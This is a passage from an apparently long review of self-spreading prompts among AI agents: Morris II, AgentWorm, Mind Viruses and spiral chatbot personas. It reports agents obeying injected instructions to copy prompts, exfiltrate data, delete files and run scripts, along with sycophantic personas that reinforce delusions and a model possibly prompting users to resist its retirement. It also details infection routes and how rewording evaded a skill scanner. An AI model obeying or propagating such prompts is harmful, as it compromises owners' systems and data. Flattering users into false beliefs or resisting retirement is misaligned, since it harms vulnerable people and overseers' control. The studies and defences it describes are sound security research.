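3. The agent's tools deliver the output to another agent, for example as an email or a chat message.
4. The second agent reads it, and the cycle starts again.

### The email assistants of Morris II

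Cohen, Bitton and Nassi were the first to demonstrate this cycle, in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). They called their prompt Morris II, after the Morris Worm, which spread across the Internet in 1988. They built an email assistant and tested it on real emails from the energy company Enron. When the assistant drafted an email, it searched a database of earlier emails and gave the most relevant ones to the model as background, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

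The assistant automatically stored incoming emails in a database, so it could retrieve an infected one later, when the user was writing to somebody else. The prompt in the infected email had three parts: text to make the model drop its usual restrictions, an instruction to copy the whole prompt into the output, and an instruction to add private details from the other retrieved emails. The recipient's assistant then stored the new email too. The attacker only had to send one message and did not need to know which model or database the victims used.

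About one in five of the emails the model generated compromised a new assistant. An infected assistant that sent ten emails, each to a different uninfected assistant, would therefore infect about two others on average, an R of 2. This assumes nobody reads the drafts before they are sent, though a block of unfamiliar instructions would be hard to miss. Cohen and colleagues tested only their own assistant, in a laboratory, to avoid releasing a worm.

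They also proposed a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which compares the model's input with its output. A prompt that copies itself leaves the same passage in both. The detector caught every worm in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. Where worms are rare, most of its alarms could still be false. At those rates, if 10 of 100,000 messages were infected, the detector would catch all 10 and raise about 1,500 false alarms.

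### Prompts in an agent's own files

Morris II depended on the assistant retrieving the right email at the right time. A self-spreading prompt can persist more reliably in many newer agents, because they keep their personality, working rules and notes in files that carry over between sessions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active copies, loads several of these files into the *system prompt*, the opening text that holds the owner's standing instructions. The agent can also edit these files, so if a stranger persuades it to save text in one of them, that text loads at the start of every session and looks like something the owner wrote.

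Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, reduce the process to three events. The agent writes outside text to a file, the model later reads the file, and the agent then does something risky, such as sending a message or running a program. The events may be days apart, and the agent is allowed to do each one. Zha and Wang conclude that in such systems reading can be more dangerous than writing. Their chain needs both, but they are right that harmful text has no effect if no model reads the file.

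Researchers studied three open-source agent programs, whose names they are withholding while the developers work on fixes. They traced through the source code which files end up in the model's input, and found 31 that an attacker could use. The most useful were task lists that agents consult on a schedule, because an infected agent then reads the prompt and passes it on without anybody contacting it. A prompt sent in one message spread through a chain of three agents in each program, and through a mixed chain whose agents ran different programs. In another test, an infected agent with few permissions got a more powerful agent to carry out the attacker's instructions.

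These results show that such chains are possible but give little indication of how often they succeed. Zha and Wang do not report how many attempts they made. Both language models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied 100% of the time. They take this as a sign that the weakness lies more in the design of the agents than in any particular model, but results from two models are weak evidence for that.

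### How often AgentWorm succeeded

The five models that Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested in *AgentWorm* differed a great deal. The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private network. An infected agent tried to get a new one to save the prompt in its working rules by sending a link to a web page with the text, recommending that it install a *skill* (an add-on from a public marketplace), or putting the text itself in a chat message. Each prompt also contained one of three harmful instructions: collect information about the computer, use up its resources, or fetch further orders from the attacker.

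A trial counted as a success only if the new agent saved the prompt, carried out the harmful action after a restart and passed the prompt on during an ordinary conversation. Of the 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of route, action and model, 63% succeeded.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Chat message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
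| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super usually resisted harmful instructions in a web page or chat message but nearly always followed them in a skill, which is a type of add-on. Installing an add-on normally involves following set-up steps, so the harmful step probably looked less out of place there. The kind of harmful action also mattered, although Zhang and colleagues say it made no difference. Their success rates ranged from 57% for fetching orders to 69% for collecting information, with 750 trials each, a gap too large to put down to chance.

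The infected agent could make up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation. DeepSeek-V3.2 complied on the first attempt in 54% of trials and by the third in 78%. A model's answer varies from one run to the next, so a repeated request can succeed where the first one failed. Three independent attempts at 54% each would have succeeded 90% of the time, so these attempts were not fully independent.

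Once an agent had saved the prompt, it never removed it. In a separate test, the prompt survived five restarts in all 90 cases. Zhang and colleagues also let chains run for up to five steps. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 steps and those that used web pages averaged 4.1, because every agent pointed the next one to the same source. Chains of chat messages averaged 3.0. Each model reworded the message a little, and an order from a coordinator gradually turned into a suggestion from a colleague.

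To project these rates onto all 40,000 copies of OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an infected agent meets five others in every round of contact. That gives R = 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. In their model, about 95% of agents end up infected even if owners clean 5% of the infected ones each round, and between 37% and 58% if owners clean half. But R is proportional to the assumed number of contacts, and the model treats every agent as equally exposed and equally easy to infect. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in reality because busy channels would bury the prompt, some owners would have changed the default settings, and people might notice an odd request.

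### Ideas that agents pass on in conversation

AgentWorm's prompts pose as routine set-up instructions. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) instead studies beliefs or goals that one agent adopts and then persuades others to adopt, which makes them closer to rumours or ideologies. The researchers had a language model write variations of a text, tested how well each one spread, and then had the model write new variations on the best.

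In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project. One of them had the idea in its instructions and could only send messages. After 30 turns, another model read each agent's private notes, and an agent counted as infected only if its notes clearly promoted the idea. Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The others were the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans.

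The harmless ideas spread more easily. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents began writing code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Infected Gemini agents often discussed converting or isolating the others. Serious actions were rarer. In just one of 20 runs, an agent started probing the cloud system it was running on.

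The original agent did much of the persuading. When it could reach only one teammate, the idea seldom spread to the rest of the team. A second experiment therefore tested longer chains. Two agents talked for ten turns each, the researchers wiped the conversation, and an infected agent then met a new one, keeping only its saved files.

Ideas could survive ten such meetings, but they often changed. A declaration about the rights of AI systems became a general promise to treat other minds as real. A claim that agents owe their existence to American technology became a remark about the type of processor and operating system they ran on. The share of agents that passed something on did not fall as the original content was lost. Breeding produced texts that partly prevented these changes by including an instruction to copy the text word for word.

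The researchers also bred prompts that made agents save a file advertising a cryptocurrency, tamper with a programming tool, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread steadily over several meetings. An agent with the prompt in its personality file, which loads automatically, infected 55% of the new agents it met. An agent with the prompt in some other file infected 17%, mostly because it never brought the subject up. Since 88% of infected agents had the prompt in their personality file, the average infection rate is about 50%, and R would be above 1 if each infected agent met more than two new ones.

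Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to these prompts. Even when the researchers put one in its personality file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the first experiment, so a model that rejects a harmful belief may still accept a harmful task. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had bred the prompts on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, though they also tried and failed to breed prompts against Sonnet 4.6.

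In runs of 20 meetings, some altered copies spread better than the original. One alteration added a claim that the text came from a particular agent that could be trusted. Another added a growing list of the agents that had passed the text on, much as luck letters included stories about earlier recipients.

Papadopoulos and colleagues describe their experiments as somewhat artificial. The agents began with almost nothing in their files, had plenty of time to talk and could rewrite part of their own system prompt. Agents with years of accumulated notes might be easier or harder to infect.

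### Resonance, echoes and continuity

Many of the bred texts had a peculiar style that had little to do with whales or countries. They described agents as nodes or mirrors, referred to resonance and echoes, and discussed consciousness and surviving memory loss at length. If this style helps an idea spread, breeding should have made it more common. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this by comparing the successful texts with new ones that had not gone through selection.

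Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of the new texts and 99% of the successful ones. The language of resonance appeared in 29% and 22%, and talk of a coming convergence or unity in 50% and 14%. So the style came mainly from the model that wrote the texts. Several other models also produce it when asked for such a text. The style also came partly from the request, since the share of new texts about consciousness and persistence dropped to 53% when the researchers removed hints about lost memory from their instructions.

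The style could still help texts spread even if selection did not produce it. In the programming team, ideas, especially harmful ones, spread less well after a model rewrote the texts to remove the themes. Rewriting itself caused some of the drop, since versions that kept two of the themes also spread less well than the originals, though the difference was usually smaller. In the chain of meetings, one rewritten text about American dominance spread better than its original, and some texts bred without the themes from the start spread well. For the prompts that ordered an action, removing the themes made little difference overall.

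An experiment on the internal activity of two smaller models provides some further evidence. The researchers measured how each model's activity differed between texts with the themes and plain versions of the same texts, then added that difference while the model was working. This made the models more likely to contact another agent. But the themed texts may also have urged sharing more strongly, in which case the added activity would partly represent the urging. The themes seem to help ideas spread somewhat, especially harmful ones, but an idea can spread without them. Similar language appears in the spiral personas that people pass on.

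### Following an order and taking up an idea

An agent infected by AgentWorm mistakes a stranger's message for a legitimate set-up step and carries it out. Agents in *Mind Viruses* were more likely to discuss a message before acting on it. One agreed to spread the cryptocurrency advertisement because it liked the idea of agents keeping up a tradition despite losing their memories, and it said beforehand that it would refuse anything deceptive. The two cases differ in practice, whether or not a model really believes anything.

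An instruction has to reach the next agent more or less intact to work. AgentWorm's chat messages became less effective as models reworded them, but links and skills did not. An idea can survive rewording, though it may turn into a different idea. If every agent put the idea in its own words, the Virtual Donkey would have less to match, because it checks for text that appears in both input and output.

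An idea can also influence behaviour that its author never mentioned. When the researchers asked an agent infected with the AI welfare idea for tips on shutting down some outdated agents, it said it was the wrong one to advise them and spoke of the inherent worth of minds. AgentWorm's order to collect information about a computer would be irrelevant to that request.

The two kinds overlap, since the ideas that lasted longest did so by adding orders to copy the text exactly. Neither kind compels its reader, because agents given a suitable warning refused. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention earlier work on strings of characters that come closer to compulsion, making a model repeat them as soon as they enter its input. Those strings spread effectively but leave the agent unable to do anything else.

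### Warnings, sandboxes and tracking

The warning in *Mind Viruses* was one paragraph in the agent's personality file. It described self-spreading ideas and instructed the agent not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. None of the four action prompts spread among agents with this warning, and some of those agents persuaded infected ones to delete the prompt. The researchers then bred more than 150 new prompts specifically against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with the warning, but none got past the first new agent.

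Warnings did much less against AgentWorm. Across four of the models, the attack succeeded 65% of the time without a warning. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and a rule to treat outside content as data instead of instructions reduced it to 53%. The difference between those two results is too small to be meaningful with 180 trials each. A rule against changing configuration files at a stranger's request reduced the success rate to 37%.

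The wording of the warnings may explain much of the contrast. None of the AgentWorm warnings mentioned requests to pass something on, which these prompts almost always need. The warnings were also alongside the injected text in the agent's own files, and the model often followed whichever gave more specific steps. But the two studies used different models and routes of infection, and neither tested the other's warnings. So the near-total protection in *Mind Viruses* may not carry over to an agent that installs a harmful skill.

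*Mind Viruses* also found that agents with no task and no defined personality were the easiest to infect. Agents with a task often focused on it and failed to pass the prompt on. Agents were more suspicious of messages when told in their instructions that they were on a social network.

Other defences do not depend on the model's judgement. OpenClaw has a setting that limits which commands an agent can run. In the AgentWorm tests it stopped every harmful action, but agents still saved the prompt in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because they edit files with a different tool that the setting does not restrict. OpenClaw can also run an agent's tools in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that discards changes to the agent's files when the session ends. With the sandbox on, no infection succeeded. The sandbox would presumably also discard edits that the owner wanted, and it might not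 stop an idea that spreads within one long session, as in the programming team. Zhang and colleagues checked 82 OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on the code-sharing site GitHub and found none with the sandbox switched on, though people who publish their settings may not be typical.

Scanning add-ons is a weaker barrier. Hermes Agent, a similar program by other developers, checks skills against more than 65 rules before installing them. It blocked all of AgentWorm's original skills. After Zhang and colleagues reworded them, all of them passed, and the attack succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% when it used skills on OpenClaw with the same model.

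Zha and Wang propose a system, RTW-A, that tracks where text comes from. Software separate from the model marks every file that outside text may have influenced, and blocks the model from reading those files while it can still take risky actions. When an agent has to read something from outside, such as an email, it cannot send messages or run programs until a reset, an outside check or a person's approval restores those abilities. The agent cannot change its core files, and its long-term memory accepts only short entries in a fixed format.

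Zha and Wang prove that no prompt can complete the sequence of writing, reading and acting under this system, provided that the software checks every relevant read and action and never loses a mark. The proof follows almost directly from the rules, since each rule forbids one of the steps. It is harder to show that an agent remains useful under these rules. An agent that answers email constantly reads outside text and then sends a message, which the rules restrict. They report that the system blocked all their attacks on one of the three programs without disrupting legitimate work, but they give no figures for delays or failed tasks.

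### A worm that persuades nobody

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), also describes a language model that spreads between computers, but it does so by exploiting weaknesses in the computers themselves. The worm carries an open model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. It looks for a weakness in each computer it can reach, works out an attack and installs a copy of itself. When it takes over a computer with a suitable processor, it runs the model there, so the attacker pays nothing for further infections and no AI company can cut it off.

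Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines that they had set up with common weaknesses. In seven days it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines on average, or 70% of the network, and copied itself to 20.4. It also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. The rates would be lower on a well-maintained network, but the researchers had deliberately given the worm no means of hiding.

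This worm uses its language model to attack other computers. Those computers do not have to read a message or accept a request to be captured, so this worm, like the Slammer worm of 2003, falls outside the subject as defined earlier. Telling agents to distrust self-spreading ideas would not help against it. Patching helps, but fixing one vulnerability is not enough because the worm can look for another.

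### The search for real cases on Moltbook

All the infections described so far happened in systems the researchers controlled. The best place to look for spread outside a laboratory is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of them at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of its posts up to 18 March 2026, which held about 700,000 posts after they removed one spam campaign. A keyword search for signs such as calls to repost or to change an agent's files narrowed these to about 35,000. A language model then classified around 2,000 of them, by some 400 authors, as attempts to start something like a mind virus.

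They found several attempts but no clear case of a prompt passing from agent to agent. The most prominent was a request that agents post in a particular forum and include the whole request in all their later posts. Seven accounts, which posted at matching intervals and probably belonged to one person, wrote the great majority of the posts. Some other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did, so they do not seem to have recruited any more agents.

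A partial exception was Crustafarianism, an invented religion for agents. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, but others kept posting about it briefly after that agent slowed down. The posts invited agents to run an installation command that replaced their personality files. Other agents made fewer than ten posts containing that command. The religion was popular with people online, who may have told their agents to join.

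This search might have missed subtly worded ideas because it began with explicit phrases, and posts do not show what agents saved in their files. But an experiment had a similar result. The researchers built a small copy of Moltbook and tried to breed posts that would spread on it. Some posts infected an agent that read them, but when that agent wrote its own post, it mixed the prompt with other things it had read, and the new post infected no other agents. The researchers had some success only with a post that got agents to run a script, which then replaced the personality file directly. This worked for one step about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4.

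Attackers may also have little reason to write self-spreading prompts for an open network like Moltbook. Any post there can reach any agent, so flooding the site with automated posts is easier. Papadopoulos and colleagues think self-spreading prompts would be more useful inside a company where only a few agents deal with the public and the ones with valuable permissions talk only to other agents.

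## Chatbot personas that users spread

The search of Moltbook found no clear case of AI agents passing a prompt along by themselves, but on Reddit, people have been doing the copying for chatbots since early 2025. Adele Lopez (2025) describes this in unusual detail in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. To find out what chatbots were doing with users who seemed to have become psychotic, she looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of possible accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and found that psychosis was a small part of a larger pattern.

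Lopez called the chatbot characters she kept finding *spiral personas* because they write constantly about "the Spiral", which seems to stand for self-awareness, unity among AIs and endless growth. By her account, they also persuade users to do things for them, including bringing out similar personas for other people.

### From awakening to public projects

The typical user Lopez describes has been talking a great deal to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and reports in April 2025 that it has "awakened". In May the user introduces the persona on Reddit and posts a long manifesto in its voice about its consciousness. The pair now call themselves a "dyad", and the relationship often becomes romantic. The user stops posting about their earlier interests. In June the pair begin a project, such as a discussion forum, a mystical treatise or a campaign for AI rights. By July the chatbot is writing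 almost all of the user's posts.

Some users also copied and pasted messages between two personas. In one exchange, the personas switched to an encoding that people cannot easily read, so the users probably did not know what they were passing on.

Lopez says the timing varied a lot and that she ordered the stages partly for the sake of the story. She does not say how many accounts went through all the stages.

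Two kinds of text help the personas continue. A *seed* is a short prompt that produces a kind of persona, and a *spore* is a stored description that lets a user restore a particular persona. People make seeds for others to try. They mostly keep spores for themselves, often to move a persona to another company's model, though some publish them widely. A commenter on Lopez's post reported using one condensed text to bring back the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though models that reason before answering soon dropped the character.

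Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half of them produced the right sort of persona. This is a tiny sample. If she tried four and two worked, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 7% to 93%. A seed that works also has to get its user to publish it. Suppose that 1,000 people see a seed, 1% of them try it, it works half the time, and one in ten of the successful users posts it for another 1,000 people. Then

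R = 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

and the seed dies out. If three in ten post it, R is 1.5 and it can keep spreading. Lopez's test helps with only one of these four numbers, and the other three are invented.

### The part GPT-4o played

Lopez found almost nothing like this pattern before January 2025, although GPT-4o had been available since May 2024. A few cases appeared early in the year, and the number rose sharply at the start of April. Lopez suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March caused the rise, because the other suggested causes came too late. Many people blamed an update that made the model flatter its users, which came weeks after the rise began, in late April. Users themselves often credited a feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats, which arrived slightly after the rise began, on 10 April.

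Nearly all the cases Lopez could trace began with ChatGPT, and probably with GPT-4o. Part of the reason is that so many people used GPT-4o. According to an estimate Lopez cites, it handled about 65% of ChatGPT queries, so it would account for most cases even if every model were equally prone to them. The stronger evidence for ChatGPT's role is that she found almost no awakenings among people who had never used it. The exception was one unusual case in which the user seems to have talked only to DeepSeek.

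OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, and Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably that month. Some seeds also worked on GPT-5, so if seeds and spores had been enough to sustain the phenomenon, losing one model should have mattered less. But paying users got GPT-4o back within days and activity stayed lower, so the model's absence can't be the only reason for the decline.

Lopez regards the persona as the agent and the model as little more than the material it runs on. A pseudonymous critic argues in *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) that if one model starts most of the cases, that model's training explains more than her account allows. The August decline fits the critic's view better than hers.

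### Why Lopez calls most of them parasitic

Lopez writes that psychosis was the exception, that many cases looked benign, and that the effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. She still thinks most spiral personas are parasitic, mainly because they reinforce users' false beliefs, including users' exaggerated sense of their own importance. In her view, flattery alone is sycophancy, and it becomes parasitism when it also tends to produce more personas. This doesn't require intent, since parasites in nature don't plan either. She thinks the behaviour most likely emerged without a plan, through personas that usually mean no harm.

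Her post contains little evidence for the word "most". When a commenter asked what the delusions were, Lopez said she had left them out because she wanted to protect the users from hostile attention and because many cases were borderline. She had tried to write that most instances were harmless, but couldn't honestly say so. She had good reasons to withhold the details, but nobody else can check her judgement without them.

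Lopez also considers whether the personas act deliberately. People with very different interests ended up with the same themes, and some were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts. She thinks this convergence may be a sign of what the models want. Her critic replies that the models learned from largely the same text, and that models released after April 2025 may also have learned from posts about spiral personas. Papadopoulos and colleagues likewise found talk of resonance and consciousness in texts that had never passed between agents. The critic proposes asking pre-boom models neutral questions about the gap between one chat and the next. If they used the same unusual vocabulary, the posts could not be its source.

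Another commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. A prion adds very little information, because the other protein could already take that shape. If seeds work like this, two similar personas may be connected only by the model that produced them. Bennett and colleagues could reconstruct the family tree of a chain letter because people had copied its mistakes, but a persona that a model writes afresh each time leaves far fewer such clues.

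### The objection from belief

Nostalgebraist, the commenter who had asked about the delusions, thought that Lopez had left out what the users believed. The personas claim to be conscious beings in a precarious situation. Somebody who believed this would have an ordinary reason to post strange texts for them, which is to help someone in trouble. The belief is probably false, but people who act on it are choosing to help, out of misguided altruism, and a parasite's host doesn't usually choose to help it. Nostalgebraist compared Lopez's account to a study of Christianity that describes the churches, the conversions and the style of the New Testament, but never mentions that Christians think their religion is true.

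A third commenter thought such a study would be very useful, because texts that claim to come from a sentient AI will spread better whether or not the claim is true, and one can study their spread without settling that question. Nostalgebraist agreed that the truth of the claim could be set aside, but not its effect on people, because the claim helps a text spread only through how readers respond to it. A theory that leaves out readers' reasons cannot predict which texts will spread, or explain why this idea did better than the hundreds of others its readers came across.

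Chain letters support nostalgebraist on this point. VanArsdale could calculate how fast a letter spread without knowing what anyone thought of it, but he had to consider what recipients feared to explain why "Do not send money" helped letters spread.

Lopez replied that most of the users acted out of altruism, curiosity and other understandable motives, but that many also felt special for being part of a new era, a feeling the chatbot had encouraged. She did not think their consent made any difference, because an ant infected with a *Cordyceps* fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, and the fungus would still be a parasite. She saw the same pattern in the harmless and harmful cases, so she considered them one species, like *E. coli*, which is mostly beneficial but sometimes causes infections.

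This is a fair defence of the word "parasite", but the objection about prediction still stands. The two motives should lead people to stop for different reasons. An altruist would stop once they no longer believed the persona was conscious, while someone who enjoyed being special might lose interest on learning that many others had received the same message. Lopez's observations fit both. Users most often recovered after the chatbot told too blatant a lie, and some resented seeing "their" insights elsewhere. Interviews with former users might show which motive mattered more. They might also settle a question raised in the comments about whether the chatbot gave people an inflated sense of importance or they already had one.

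### Predictions from parasitology

*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay that three parasitologists read in draft, examines what would follow if the comparison with parasites were right. It redefines the parasite as the pattern of information, or meme, that gets copied, and treats the persona as a symptom of it. A persona can therefore be kind and sincere while the pattern behind it does harm. The persona's apparent suffering, or even real suffering, might be one reason people pass the pattern on.

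In biology, a parasite that depends on long contact with its host does badly if it disables the host too soon. One that can survive elsewhere, for example in contaminated water, can afford to do more damage. The essay applies this to four ways in which a persona might spread:

| Route | What the user has to keep doing | Expected harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Long private relationship | Returning to the chatbot | Low |
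| Recruiting other people online | Functioning well enough to post | Higher |
| Text that ends up in training data | Nothing after uploading it | Potentially the highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | Unclear, as nothing selects against it |

Four predictions follow from the theory. Distinct variants should appear for different audiences and ways of spreading, and if spiral personas still look much the same in late 2026, that counts against the theory. Features that help the personas spread, such as a wish for continuity and advocacy of AI rights, should last, while decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols should change. If AI companies try to suppress the personas, variants that evade detection should appear, perhaps within months. Harm should be mostly either very mild or severe, with fewer cases in between, though the essay presents this prediction with the least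 confidence.

The essay lists several ways the comparison with parasites fails. Ideas can mix freely, so they may not form stable lineages. Language models can reason about what works, whereas a parasite has to wait for a useful mutation. Companies replace models every few months and control much of the environment in which the patterns would evolve. A user's breakdown would normally be bad for a parasite, but it may attract attention and help a persona spread. With this many exceptions, a failed prediction might be only weak evidence against the theory.

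The first prediction is due at about the end of 2026, and there is little evidence so far. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes communities interested in AI sentience as converging on recursion, awakening, mirrors and portals, with the spiral at the centre. This suggests that the decoration has not changed much. But the paper cites Lopez for the spiral, so it may partly be describing the same posts. Testing the prediction would need a dated collection of seeds and personas from each route.

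The same paper gives an example relevant to the training route. In 2024, academics invented an eye disease and described it in two obviously bogus papers on a preprint server. Language models later presented the disease as real to people who asked for medical information. A small amount of text can evidently affect later models' answers. Reviving a persona would take more than getting a model to repeat a false fact, and the example does not show that this has happened.

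### Nineteen users' chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from using chatbots. Some responded to a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations and, unlike Reddit posts, show what the chatbots said in private. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

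The researchers defined 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might say, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient. A language model then scored how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. In a check of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Its kappa, a score on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters. It did far worse on some codes, such as whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, where its kappa was 0.08.

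More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. These are correlations, so romantic messages may lengthen conversations or may be more common in ones that would have been long anyway.

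The logs support Lopez's claim that chatbots encourage users' false beliefs and sense of importance, at least among people who came to harm. They also contain a clear example of a spore. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many conversations and kept revising it. Several participants used rituals or coded messages to keep "their" chatbot or to check that it was still the same one.

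The study provides little information about spread. None of its 28 codes covers a chatbot asking the user to post something or recruit anyone. Two participants felt they needed to take their discoveries to authorities such as the media or scientific institutions, and another tried to found a church, but the user with the spore seems to have kept it private. Much of what the logs contain also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the chatbot agreed too often. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, such agreement can produce delusions without any persona or spreading.

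The two studies appear to conflict on romance. Lopez was surprised to find that romantic or sexual roleplay did not predict who would be affected. In Moore and colleagues' study, at least 15 of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest in their chatbot (the paper gives the number as 15 in one place and 19 in another). Both findings could be right if the romance usually developed after the awakening, as it did in Lopez's typical case.

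### What is still missing

These studies don't show how common the problem is. Lopez did not publish a count of cases, and any count would miss people who never post about their persona. For scale, 2,000 real cases among the 190 million daily ChatGPT users she cites would be about one in 95,000. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, so their 19 cases cannot show how often heavy use leads to delusion.

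Neither study has a control group. Lopez thinks the strongest risk factors are psychedelics or heavy cannabis use, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. She searched communities devoted to AI sentience, which presumably attract people with that last interest. A comparison with equally heavy users who never encountered a spiral persona would show which of these factors matter. A comparison group in Moore and colleagues' study could show whether GPT-4o flattered unharmed users just as much.

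The biggest gap in the parasite theory is the rate of transmission. Suppose that GPT-4o produces 100 new cases a week without any seed, and that each case leads to R more on average. If R is below 1 and the numbers are steady, the weekly total is 100 / (1 − R). That gives 100 cases if nothing is spreading (R = 0) and 200 if R = 0.5, with half of the 200 coming from earlier cases. Either way, cases would rise after an update that made the personas more common and fall when OpenAI withdrew the model, so the timing Lopez describes doesn't show whether the personas spread. R equals the share of cases that came from an earlier one, so researchers could estimate it roughly by asking a representative sample of newly affected users whether they had first seen a seed or someone else's persona. Lopez says users had often started with a seed, but she based this on the few transcripts she could find.

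### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested within hours, many on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Lopez at first thought the model had found such a successful tactic by luck, but later became less sure. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's related warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

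*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% appealed to rights or fairness, compared with 15% of the others. Grief and attachment were not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI had made the change. Twitter and Reddit users have protested in similar ways when those companies imposed changes.

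*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) also covers the following months, using 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave reasons for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% the style and quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Of the posts that made specific demands, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access to the model, and 12% raised the rights or welfare of people or AI systems. Wu classified the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, and has so far published only preliminary reliability checks.

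These studies show that people had several ordinary reasons to defend a product they valued. Neither records whether a chatbot suggested or wrote a post, so they do not rule out that GPT-4o encouraged some of its defenders. Lopez did find chatbots and users writing appeals for AI rights together. Showing that the model's outputs secured its survival would require private logs in which it urged users to campaign before they had thought of it, and evidence that this urging made them more likely to campaign.

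GPT-4o would count as a good program under Dawkins's distinction between good programs and viruses, since people tried it and recommended it. That classification is less certain because GPT-4o flatters the people who judge it. A user who says that GPT-4o understands them better than anyone else may be describing a real benefit or repeating what the chatbot told them.

Many campaigners also believed that a companion would not be the same without GPT-4o, which would make spores pointless. Lai found few posts about moving a companion to another service, and one user wrote that a companion called Rui was not himself without GPT-4o. People who believe this will try to keep the model rather than use spores to take the persona elsewhere. These views may have changed as the final retirement approached. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building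 DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions at that time.

A second protest failed. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had restored GPT-4o the first time because some paying customers needed longer to adapt and preferred its warmth. Newer models now had more personality and more settings for tone. Posts under the hashtag peaked around the retirement date, at a higher level than the previous August, but OpenAI still retired the model. The first protest probably succeeded largely because OpenAI had given no warning and customers had no replacement they liked.

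GPT-4o remained available to developers after it left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But Wu reports that OpenAI removed the continually updated version on 17 February, and that as of August 2026 the latest fixed version dated from November 2024. That version predates the March 2025 update that Lopez blames for the boom, so outside researchers cannot access the version they would need to test her explanation.

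## Whether a dangerous message can be made safe before it is read

Someone who inspects a suspicious package or a persona seed knows which computers or models could run it, and has usually seen others like it. Someone inspecting a message from another civilisation would have neither advantage. Nobody has received such a message, but for more than twenty years a few scientists have argued about whether people could make one safe before reading it. The debate is part of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which astronomers look for signs of technology beyond Earth, mostly artificial radio signals.

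### Carrigan's quarantine

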